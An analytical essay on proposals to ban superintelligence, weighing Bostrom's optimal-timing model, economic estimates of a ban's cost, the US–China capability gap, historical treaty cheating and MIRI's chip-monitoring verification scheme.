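Discounting also lengthens the best wait in the worked example, from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, people lose more by waiting, so the best wait gets shorter. This is partly offset if people value each extra year less as their lives get longer, which makes them more cautious and lengthens the wait. The table shows Bostrom's results when the risk falls by a tenth each year.

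| Assumptions | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years are worth less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Waits can be much longer when safety research makes slow progress. For a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the model's optimal wait is 29 years with a 3% discount rate. Without discounting, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Anyone using the model to choose the length of a ban would therefore need to know how dangerous superintelligence is, how quickly that danger is falling and how much people value the distant future. Nobody has reliable figures for the first two,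 and people disagree about the third.

The best launch date also depends on a person's age and health. By the same formula, without discounting, someone with 60 years left should wait about four years in the 20% case, while someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and cannot wait as long.

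### When killing most people scores the same as risking everyone

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. The problem is that the model would then give the same score to a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life as to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would regard the first as an atrocity, but the second is arguably worse, because survivors of the first could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would be final.

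The problem remains at lower risks. In the worked example, the recommended launch has an 18.6% chance of killing everyone, which scores the same as the certain death of about 1.5 billion people.

Bostrom replies that he did not mean to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level, and his later models add some of the factors it omits. He also says that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even when the expected results are the same. A lottery would leave people with very unequal lives, which some would find unjust even if everyone started with the same chance.

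The moral distinction between killing people and failing to save them is reasonable, but it could also count against launching. If killing is worse, deaths from a superintelligence that someone chose to launch should weigh more than deaths from ageing during a ban. Bostrom gives them equal weight in his arithmetic.

### The people who do not yet exist

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people already alive. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected most to this, and one argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied in the comments that he does not endorse this viewpoint as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on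 preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste.

The critic accepted that governments favour the living, but thought that almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone became infertile, even if everyone lived out a happy life. Another commenter defended Bostrom by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked a simple question about it. But people can care about humanity's future without treating extinction as uniquely bad, and even modest concern for that future would make the optimal delay longer.

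If the only goal is for humanity to survive in the long run, the timing rule keeps its form, but the yearly risk that something other than AI destroys humanity replaces the yearly death rate of individuals, and m1 drops out. With an illustrative risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait in the worked example rises from eight months to about 29 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to just under 1%.

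Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used a similar method and was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. People who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Concern for future generations therefore supports a much longer delay than Bostrom's calculation does, but not necessarily a permanent ban, because waiting for ever also risks extinction if the world is dangerous enough without superintelligence.

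### Whether superintelligence would bring rejuvenation

The 97% figure assumes a dramatic extension of life and would be far lower without it. Bostrom considers this assumption conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But no existing treatment is known to reverse human ageing, and new drugs spend years in trials. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might do little for anyone else.

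Doubt alone does not defeat the argument. Suppose a safe superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of delivering rejuvenation, and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. The average prize is then:

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years

Launching would still raise life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below 77%. But adding a 3% discount rate lowers the limit to about 7%. People who doubt that rejuvenation will arrive and care less about the distant future can therefore reject the launch at risks well below the limit in Bostrom's first model.

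Bostrom points out that people would lose less by waiting for AGI if a breakthrough against ageing came without it. If they were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they might sensibly put off AGI for 50 years, because most of them would live to see it. A ban that spared medical AI and came with more funding for research on ageing might therefore answer part of his argument. But if that research failed, people who died during the ban would still have lost their chance of rejuvenation.

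### Who gets to choose

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that a safe superintelligence could extend life radically. But he objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.

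A LessWrong reader made a similar point about the surgery comparison, noting that a patient decides whether to have the operation. Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, and that his analysis doesn't settle who that should be. His reply is a fair defence of the calculation, but not of using it to justify a launch that most people oppose. But a ban would also impose a choice on people who want to take the risk, including some who are dying.

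Haggstrom also worries that policymakers will treat the paper as a recommendation to hurry, while Bostrom can deny having made one. Bostrom does state that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. But his headline comparison with surgery for a fatal condition has no such qualification. A reader who remembered only the comparison could easily conclude that Bostrom had shown that delay is a mistake.

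### The price of a 1% risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford University, also leaves future generations out of his basic estimate, but he reaches a conclusion more favourable to caution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the value that American policymakers place on preventing a death, about $10 million. This figure does not mean that someone would accept $10 million to die. It extrapolates from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth:

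0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which was about $86,000 in 2024. If the danger falls within the next two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his fuller model, the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if it places no value on future generations.

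Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death. If each life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk entirely would have been worth about a third of a year's GDP. He says many experts think the danger from advanced AI is at least as large. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly how much it would be right to spend.

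His estimate can help to judge a ban, because it shows how much lost output a given reduction in risk would justify. It is not an argument for a ban, because a country could instead spend the money on safety research, inspections or better defences against engineered viruses while development continued.

### How much danger a ban would have to remove

Sytsma estimates that keeping AI as a tool until 2045 would cost 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP in lost output, using a discount rate of 8%. The estimate is lower for a planner who strongly dislikes risk than for one more willing to take it, because the first gives less weight to the few runs in which AI agents make the economy grow explosively.

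Neither Sytsma nor Jones combines the two estimates, but the arithmetic is simple:

break-even fall in risk = cost in years of GDP × GDP per person ÷ value of a life

Lower figure: 1.2 × $86,000 ÷ $10 million ≈ 1.0%

Higher figure: 2.8 × $86,000 ÷ $10 million ≈ 2.4%

A ban that confined AI to tools until 2045 would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 to 2.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would need to believe that the ban could remove between a tenth and a quarter of it. On these numbers, anyone who puts the risk at 0.3% should reject the ban, because even eliminating that risk would not make up for the delayed benefits.

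This is only a rough guide, and several of the assumptions could change the answer:

- The RAND estimate stops at 2045. If the growth gap lasted, Sytsma calculates a cost of 2.4 to 7.7 years of GDP, which raises the break-even fall to between 2 and 6.6 points.
- Sytsma discounts future output at 8% a year, while the calculation counts the lives at full value. If the catastrophe would happen ten years from now and the lives are discounted at the same rate, the break-even range roughly doubles.
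- Sytsma's assumptions favour agents, so the true cost of forgoing them may be lower. A narrower ban that permitted some agents would cost less again.
- The $10 million figure is American. A worldwide ban would also affect people in poorer countries, where both incomes and official values of life are lower.

A ban also has to reduce the total risk, not just postpone it. If developers launched an equally dangerous system as soon as the ban ended, people would have gained some years but would face the same risk. The ban would have to last until safety research had made progress, or give governments time to build institutions that could limit the danger.

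Sytsma's estimates for shorter delays allow a more direct comparison with Bostrom. Starting rapid growth in the number of agents a year earlier is worth about 0.6 years of GDP in the median run, again at 8%. If postponing it by a year costs about the same, a one-year pause would break even by cutting the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point. In Bostrom's example without discounting, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points.

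### Where Jones and Bostrom part

The gap comes mainly from what people stand to gain, which is extra output in the break-even calculation and a cure for ageing in Bostrom's. Most people with a comfortable income would risk very little of their remaining life to become several times richer, but some would risk a good deal to live for centuries. Future generations don't explain the gap, because both calculations leave them out.

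Jones's $10 million can produce Bostrom's answer if it is applied to those extra centuries. Spread over 40 years, it comes to $250,000 per year of life. A further 1,360 years would then be worth $340 million per person, enough to outweigh a very large chance of losing the original $10 million. Even with a 3% discount rate, the gain would be worth nearly $8 million, or about 90 years of GDP per person, while the output in Sytsma's model is worth less than three years of GDP per person.

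According to Bostrom's summary, Jones found the same thing in earlier work, which modelled how long a society should run AI that raises growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction. The tolerable risk rose greatly once AI could also lower death rates. Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest. For someone who counts only people now alive, a long ban is fairly easy to justify if superintelligence would mainly make them richer, but much harder to justify if it would probably stop them ageing.

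## How a ban could move research abroad or into secret

Slower growth and later cures are worth accepting only if a ban delays superintelligence. If somebody builds it anyway, people lose the benefits and still face the danger. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) concludes that "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". It predicts that research would move to China and other less regulated places, that North Korea or Iran might pursue superintelligence secretly, and that criminals might build it from leaked code.

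That prediction combines three ways of escaping a ban, and each involves different people with different resources.

| | Moving to a country without a ban | A state that has signed a ban continuing in secret | A small group breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Profit for the company, jobs and influence for the host country | Military advantage, or fear that other states are cheating | Crime, ideology, money or fame |
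| Money | Private investors, perhaps with help from the host government | The state's budget | Usually far less than a frontier model costs |
| Staff | Whole research teams, if they agree to emigrate | Scientists whom the state can recruit and silence | A handful of people |
| Chips | Bought or rented abroad, unless export controls prevent it | Chips the state already has or can make | Rented, stolen or ordinary consumer hardware |
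| Oversight lost | The home country's courts and regulators, though the host may have its own | International inspectors and outside scientists | All of it, until someone notices |

### When companies and researchers leave

A British ban would be the easiest to escape by moving. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so it could hand a banned project to colleagues in California. Britain would lose jobs and tax revenue but perhaps not much oversight, because the AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to cooperate and already tests American models by agreement.

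American companies would find it harder to avoid an American ban by moving abroad. They would have to replace data centres that cost billions of dollars, in a country with enough spare electricity. They might also need the government's permission to export their models. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, according to Persuasion, and Anthropic had to switch both off. A government willing to do that would be very unlikely to let a company move a banned model to the Gulf.

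Researchers can move more easily than data centres. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. If American laboratories closed their frontier teams, some Chinese researchers who had settled in the United States would probably go home. An American ban could therefore give China more skilled staff, even if it didn't give it more chips.

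### The race with China

Most critics worry less about research moving abroad than about rivals who are already there. ITIF and Raus, a columnist for the conservative website Townhall, expect China to continue its work regardless of what the United States does. Raus adds that Americans need better models to defend against cyberattacks, and that a ban would leave them vulnerable while companies like DeepSeek kept improving their own models.

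Supporters of a ban largely accept the point about timing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Most measurements of the gap are similar. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

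The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI had earlier estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the American think tank CFR.

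Chinese models can look closer to American ones on public tests than on tests their developers have never seen. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 42% and 80%. The gap may be wider on the private test just because that test is harder, but developers can also train on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident.

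The evidence on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, is also mixed. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. But in a joint American and British evaluation, it scored 32% on turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models scored 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. CAISI describes the results as preliminary. If they hold up, China is further behind in cyberattacks, one of the abilities that most worry governments, than in everyday work.

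It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. The AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and a technology executive told NDTV that the gap would soon disappear. In the spring, however, CAISI thought the gap was widening, according to The Decoder, though CAISI later gave a smaller figure for GLM-5.2 than it had for DeepSeek. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) thinks the gap could reach nine months, citing American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

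A rough formula shows what these figures imply for a pause by the United States alone:

lead after the pause = lead before it − Chinese speed × length of the pause

At a speed of 1, Chinese developers keep advancing at their present rate. If the United States starts seven months ahead, a six-month pause leaves it one month ahead, and a two-year pause leaves it 17 months behind. If Chinese developers advance at half that rate, the two-year pause leaves the United States five months behind.

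Chinese AI companies might well slow down if America banned superintelligence. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's and argues that China could not keep up without American help. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. An American ban with strict export controls would make chips scarcer in China, and Chinese companies could not distil American models that were never built. But a chance to take the lead might persuade the Chinese government and private investors to spend much more.

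The formula fits a pause on all frontier development better than a ban on superintelligence alone. Under the narrower ban, American companies could keep improving weaker models, and China could overtake them only by building superintelligence. Nobody knows how long it would take either country to build it.

Amodei of Anthropic thinks democracies can slow down by no more than the American lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian thinks anxiety about China matters more than measured capability, and warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for not slowing down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so every month counts. Someone who wanted a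 short pause could use the same estimate to argue that there is time for one. But a country that used its whole lead for a pause would have no time left if the safety work took longer than planned.

Supporters reply that a ban has to be international. Miotti of ControlAI, writing in Persuasion, calls an international prohibition the only solution and suggests that participating countries use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside it. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China but think those two are not enough. They expect that without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

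Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. That is true of governments that share his view of the danger, but a government that expected to control a superintelligence would see an enormous advantage in having the first one. So far, neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to slow down, according to El Financiero.

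A national law could avoid part of the problem by taking effect only when China and other named countries had passed equivalent laws, so that the United States would not give up any lead. But the law would have no effect until then, and each government might wait for the others to move first.

If China did take the lead, outsiders might still be able to follow some of its work. Most Chinese companies publish their best models, which let CAISI test GLM-5.2 on its own servers. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more readily than the American models did, so a Chinese lead might mean weaker safeguards. Publication reveals only the finished model, so outsiders would learn little about how a company trained it or what the company uses internally. Beijing could also forbid publication if it came to see the models as strategic.

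### Bostrom's list of ways a pause can do harm

Bostrom works out how long to wait and also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits.

Under a ban, developers might continue in secret or in less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might shift AI development from civilian companies to the armed forces, where it would be less open, focus more on destructive uses and perhaps involve less competent safety work. An international agreement might tempt some countries to cheat, or lead to conflict when countries accuse each other of cheating.

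An exemption for military and national security work is a realistic worry because governments often insist on one. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a superintelligence ban had the same exemption, armed forces could legally continue the work in secret.

Bostrom's other eleven worries fall into three groups:

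- A pause might be badly timed or badly designed. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Poor rules might burden useful AI without making dangerous AI safer. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, riskier leap afterwards. A short pause might also harden into a permanent ban.
- A pause might damage society. It might cause a recession and a gloomier, more hostile politics. It might leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced. Enforcing it might require a control apparatus that pushes countries towards totalitarianism.
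- The campaign might backfire even if no pause followed. If no catastrophe came, people might stop listening to those who had warned of one. Talk of how powerful AI is might intensify the race between countries. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and the industry might close ranks and push safety researchers aside.

Bostrom gives no probabilities, and some of these dangers make others less likely. Closer monitoring of researchers, for example, would pose a greater threat to liberty but leave less room for cheating and covert work. A drafter can reduce some of the risks, such as by leaving out a military exemption or setting an end date. The four risks of campaigning, however, arise from asking for a ban, whatever it says. Bostrom also mentions that asking could help, because governments might fund more safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

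### States that sign and cheat

Scher and colleagues consider covert state projects one of the main threats to their proposed agreement. They doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities exist today but think governments may build them as they realise how superintelligence would affect their power. A large state could fund and staff such a project and hide it among data centres that do permitted work.

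In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but has no inspectors. Within about two years the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medicines. Its scientists also developed more dangerous strains of diseases such as plague and anthrax, including some that resisted antibiotics. At its height in the 1980s, Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people at several dozen sites, and the armed forces had their own laboratories.

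Outsiders got an early clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists could not disprove this until they visited the city in the 1990s. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

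American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let each other's experts visit, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Foreign experts never saw the main military laboratories.

Tens of thousands of people therefore kept a secret for about 15 years. Their silence is evidence against relying on leaks to expose a covert AI programme in a closed state. Former participants have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet work and weakened that excuse.

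In some ways a covert AI programme would be harder to hide than Biopreparat. A weapons laboratory can use much the same equipment as a vaccine factory, while training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But the same chips can run legal models, so finding them does not prove a violation. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, and engineers could train one without an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk.

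Iraq hid nuclear work from inspectors who were already in the country. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted regular visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. The effort cost billions of dollars and employed thousands of people, some of them at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that inspectors visited about twice a year. The inspectors checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and did not enter other buildings on the site.

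One of Iraq's methods also surprised foreign intelligence agencies. Iraqi engineers enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a technique that American scientists had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Much of the technical literature was public, and Iraq could make many of the parts itself.

The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council demanded that Iraq give up its nuclear weapons work and admit inspectors. A defector soon described the enrichment equipment, and in June inspectors photographed lorries taking it away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had not yet built a bomb, and the inspectors destroyed or removed what they found. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, under which countries give inspectors more information, access to undeclared places and permission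 to take environmental samples.

Better inspections did not end suspicion. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it had revived its weapons programmes. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The invasion is an extreme example of the conflict Bostrom fears when one country accuses another of cheating. A wrong accusation under a superintelligence ban could be even more dangerous, because the countries most likely to accuse each other have nuclear weapons.

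AI inspectors who visited only declared data centres would repeat the mistake at Tuwaitha. They would also lack one of the nuclear inspectors' best tools, testing dust for traces of uranium left by enrichment, because training a model leaves no chemical trace. They would have one advantage, which is that very few companies can make advanced chips. But a government might still choose, as Iraq did, a method that outsiders had dismissed, such as spreading the work across many small groups of older chips.

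### Small groups that break the law

A small group could not afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could start from a published one. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A ban could stop new releases, but nobody could recall the copies already on private computers. Turning such a model into a superintelligence would take much more work, and no small group has shown that it could do this.

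Time may make it easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued and the price of computing stayed the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million after:

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Miotti also warns in Persuasion that terrorists and other small groups may eventually have the means to build superintelligence. But much of the progress in making training cheaper comes from large laboratories that can afford to test new methods on thousands of chips. If a ban closed those laboratories, training costs would probably fall more slowly, and small groups would have to wait longer.

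In genetics, a small team broke the rules once the tools were cheap. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited a gene in human embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. The first babies born were twin girls, and a third was born to another woman in 2019. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and most scientists in the field thought it was far too early to try. But China had no criminal law specifically against this, and his team used forged ethics papers to get past the hospital's controls.

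A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found He's clinical trial in a public register in November 2018 and broke the story just before a conference in Hong Kong where He was due to speak. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had warned the public. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and no further births have come to light.

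He Jiankui needed little more than a university laboratory, a fertility clinic and a few willing couples to create gene-edited babies. A group trying to build superintelligence today would need far more equipment, which would make its work easier to detect. But He wanted fame, so he registered his trial and prepared videos to announce it. A criminal gang building superintelligence would not register or announce its work, and it would not need patients or doctors, who might talk.

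Bans on human reproductive cloning have largely held. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, dozens of countries made it illegal to clone a person. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998, and in 2001 Britain set a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. The United States has never passed a federal ban. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by members of a religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced any evidence. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has confirmed a cloned human birth.

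The law is only part of the reason that no one is known to have cloned a human. Dolly the sheep was the one success from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many cloned animals die before birth or soon after. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2017, they implanted 79 embryos and got two surviving babies. Few people want a clone, and infertile couples have better options. Scientists in Britain and several other countries could still clone embryos for research, as long as they did not start a pregnancy. The ban therefore blocked little that researchers or patients wanted.

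A ban on superintelligence would face much stronger demand than bans on human cloning did. AI companies could approach superintelligence by improving models that people already pay for, while no popular product leads gradually to a cloned baby. That made cloning easier to prohibit, even though a cloning clinic would be far easier to hide than a frontier data centre.

A superintelligence ban also has to meet a higher standard than bans on embryo editing or human cloning. Three known children from edited embryos did not undo the rules on embryo editing, and a cloned child would not endanger anyone else. If supporters are right about superintelligence, a single successful violation could cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

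### Can all three objections be right?

How far the objections about lost science and escaped research conflict depends on where the restricted research goes. A ban might end some of it, move some to countries where it continues openly and push the rest into secret:

ended + openly abroad + secret = 100%

Research that continues openly abroad still produces papers and medicines for the world. Research that has ended produces nothing, but it is no longer a danger. Secret research produces no public science, and no outsider can check it. So:

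science lost = ended + secret

research beyond the ban's reach = openly abroad + secret

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of the restricted research ends, 25% continues openly abroad and 15% continues in secret. The world loses the science from the 75% that ends or becomes secret, and the ban doesn't reach the 40% that moves abroad or becomes secret. These shares add up to 115% because both include the secret research. Without secret research they would add up to 100%, so a critic who claimed that a ban would cost the world more science would also have to accept that less research would escape it. The more research becomes secret, the more both objections can be true at once.

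A secret programme would also have good reason to hide its discoveries. OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical results from a model it has not released, but under a ban, a series of proofs or drug designs that no legal AI system could produce would be evidence of a violation. A government could pass off a few of them as human work, but probably not hundreds. It could use a forbidden system to break codes or design weapons, but foreigners would notice if it used one to run factories across the country. Biopreparat employed thousands of trained biologists for years, and their work contributed very little to medicine.

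Both objections hold only if enforcement can close open laboratories but cannot find hidden ones. That is quite likely, because the police know where the open laboratories are. Something similar happened with biological weapons, when the United States gave up its programme and the Soviet Union expanded its own. However, the Biological Weapons Convention did little harm to science, because it left nearly all of biology legal. A narrow ban on superintelligence might also do little harm. A low limit on training compute would stop much more open research and give more people a reason to evade the limit.

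Secret research would also be slower. If progress were proportional to effort, a secret programme with 15% of the former effort would take 20 years to do what open laboratories would have done in three. It would probably take less time, because it could build on everything published before the ban, and because the first thousand researchers usually achieve more than the next thousand. Even so, the programme might take many years, and for most of that time no outside scientist could point out its mistakes.

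## Finding hidden computing power

Supporters of a ban accept that some governments or companies would try to build superintelligence in secret. Their first proposal is to have inspectors count the specialised chips needed to train a frontier model and check what those chips are being used for. This would work well against large projects but poorly against small ones, which become more capable as algorithms improve.

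### Why supporters would count chips

A secret developer needs algorithms, data, electricity and chips. Algorithms and data fit on a few hard drives, and electricity has so many other uses that monitoring it closely would mean watching most of the economy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that governments could monitor chips less intrusively than the other three.

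Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

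Inspectors could instead search for secret data centres. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking the chips, partly because a hidden data centre may be hard to detect and several small ones can increasingly work together as one.

### From the factory to the monitored site

The MIRI draft begins with chips that people already own, and would require any group of them more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the government had declared to the coalition's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals. But it would apply to a university department with three standard eight-chip servers in one building. The department could keep its chips, but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them over the internet.

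Governments would look for these groups using compulsory reports, manufacturers' sales records, electricity data, interviews and inspections. They could also offer to buy the chips. Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest sites:

- groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day;
- groups of more than 1,000 by day 10;
- groups of more than 100 by day 100;
- everything else above the limit within two years.

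The draft treaty is stricter than this timetable, giving countries 120 days to find and consolidate every group of chips above the limit. The two-year figure is probably more realistic. Scher and colleagues admit that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed at a declared site. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Normally, members could buy chips from one another and non-members could not buy any, which would give countries a reason to join. The coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could also limit yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

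At the declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from the ordinary use of finished models. Chips must exchange much more data to train a large model than to run one, so inspectors could insist on slow connections between groups of chips. Customers could still use chatbots, but the groups could not easily train a model together. Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the work to see whether they got the same results. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

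These checks work less well for existing models. Chips would behave in much the same way whether a model was answering customers' questions or doing forbidden AI research, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how hard it would be to tell the difference. They consider this tolerable for the models of August 2025, which did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. But the models of late 2026 do a good deal of AI research.

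Military and intelligence sites are another weak point. Under the draft, foreign inspectors might have less physical access to them and rely more on automated checks. This would make the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, but a government would also be most likely to hide forbidden work at these sites.

### Challenge inspections and enforcement

A member with credible evidence of a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

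However, the Executive Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, so as long as the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no country is known to have used the convention's procedure since it took effect in 1997, perhaps because a formal accusation is a serious step.

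A veto might still be informative. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and the United States and China would still watch each other through their own intelligence services. But a government might also refuse in order to protect legitimate military secrets.

An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would allow any member to sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them in a military strike. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. These measures could also apply to countries that had never joined.

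Scher and colleagues compare such measures with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and with the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, the governments most able to run a large secret AI project have nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate would probably do little to restrain a country under attack. The threat of force is therefore more credible against smaller states and companies than against China or the United States, which might face only sanctions and the end of the agreement. The Council would review each strike afterwards, again by consensus, so either power could apparently block a ruling against itself.

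### How long an illegal training run would take

The 16-chip limit would not stop anyone from starting an illegal training run, but it would make the run very slow. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses as its standard. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of this speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, is a reasonable assumption:

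training time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

For 16 chips and the draft's Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues instead calculate two years. They assume the chips use less precise arithmetic, which doubles their maximum speed, and run at 50% of that maximum. Developers already train some large models this way, so two years is the safer figure for setting the limit.

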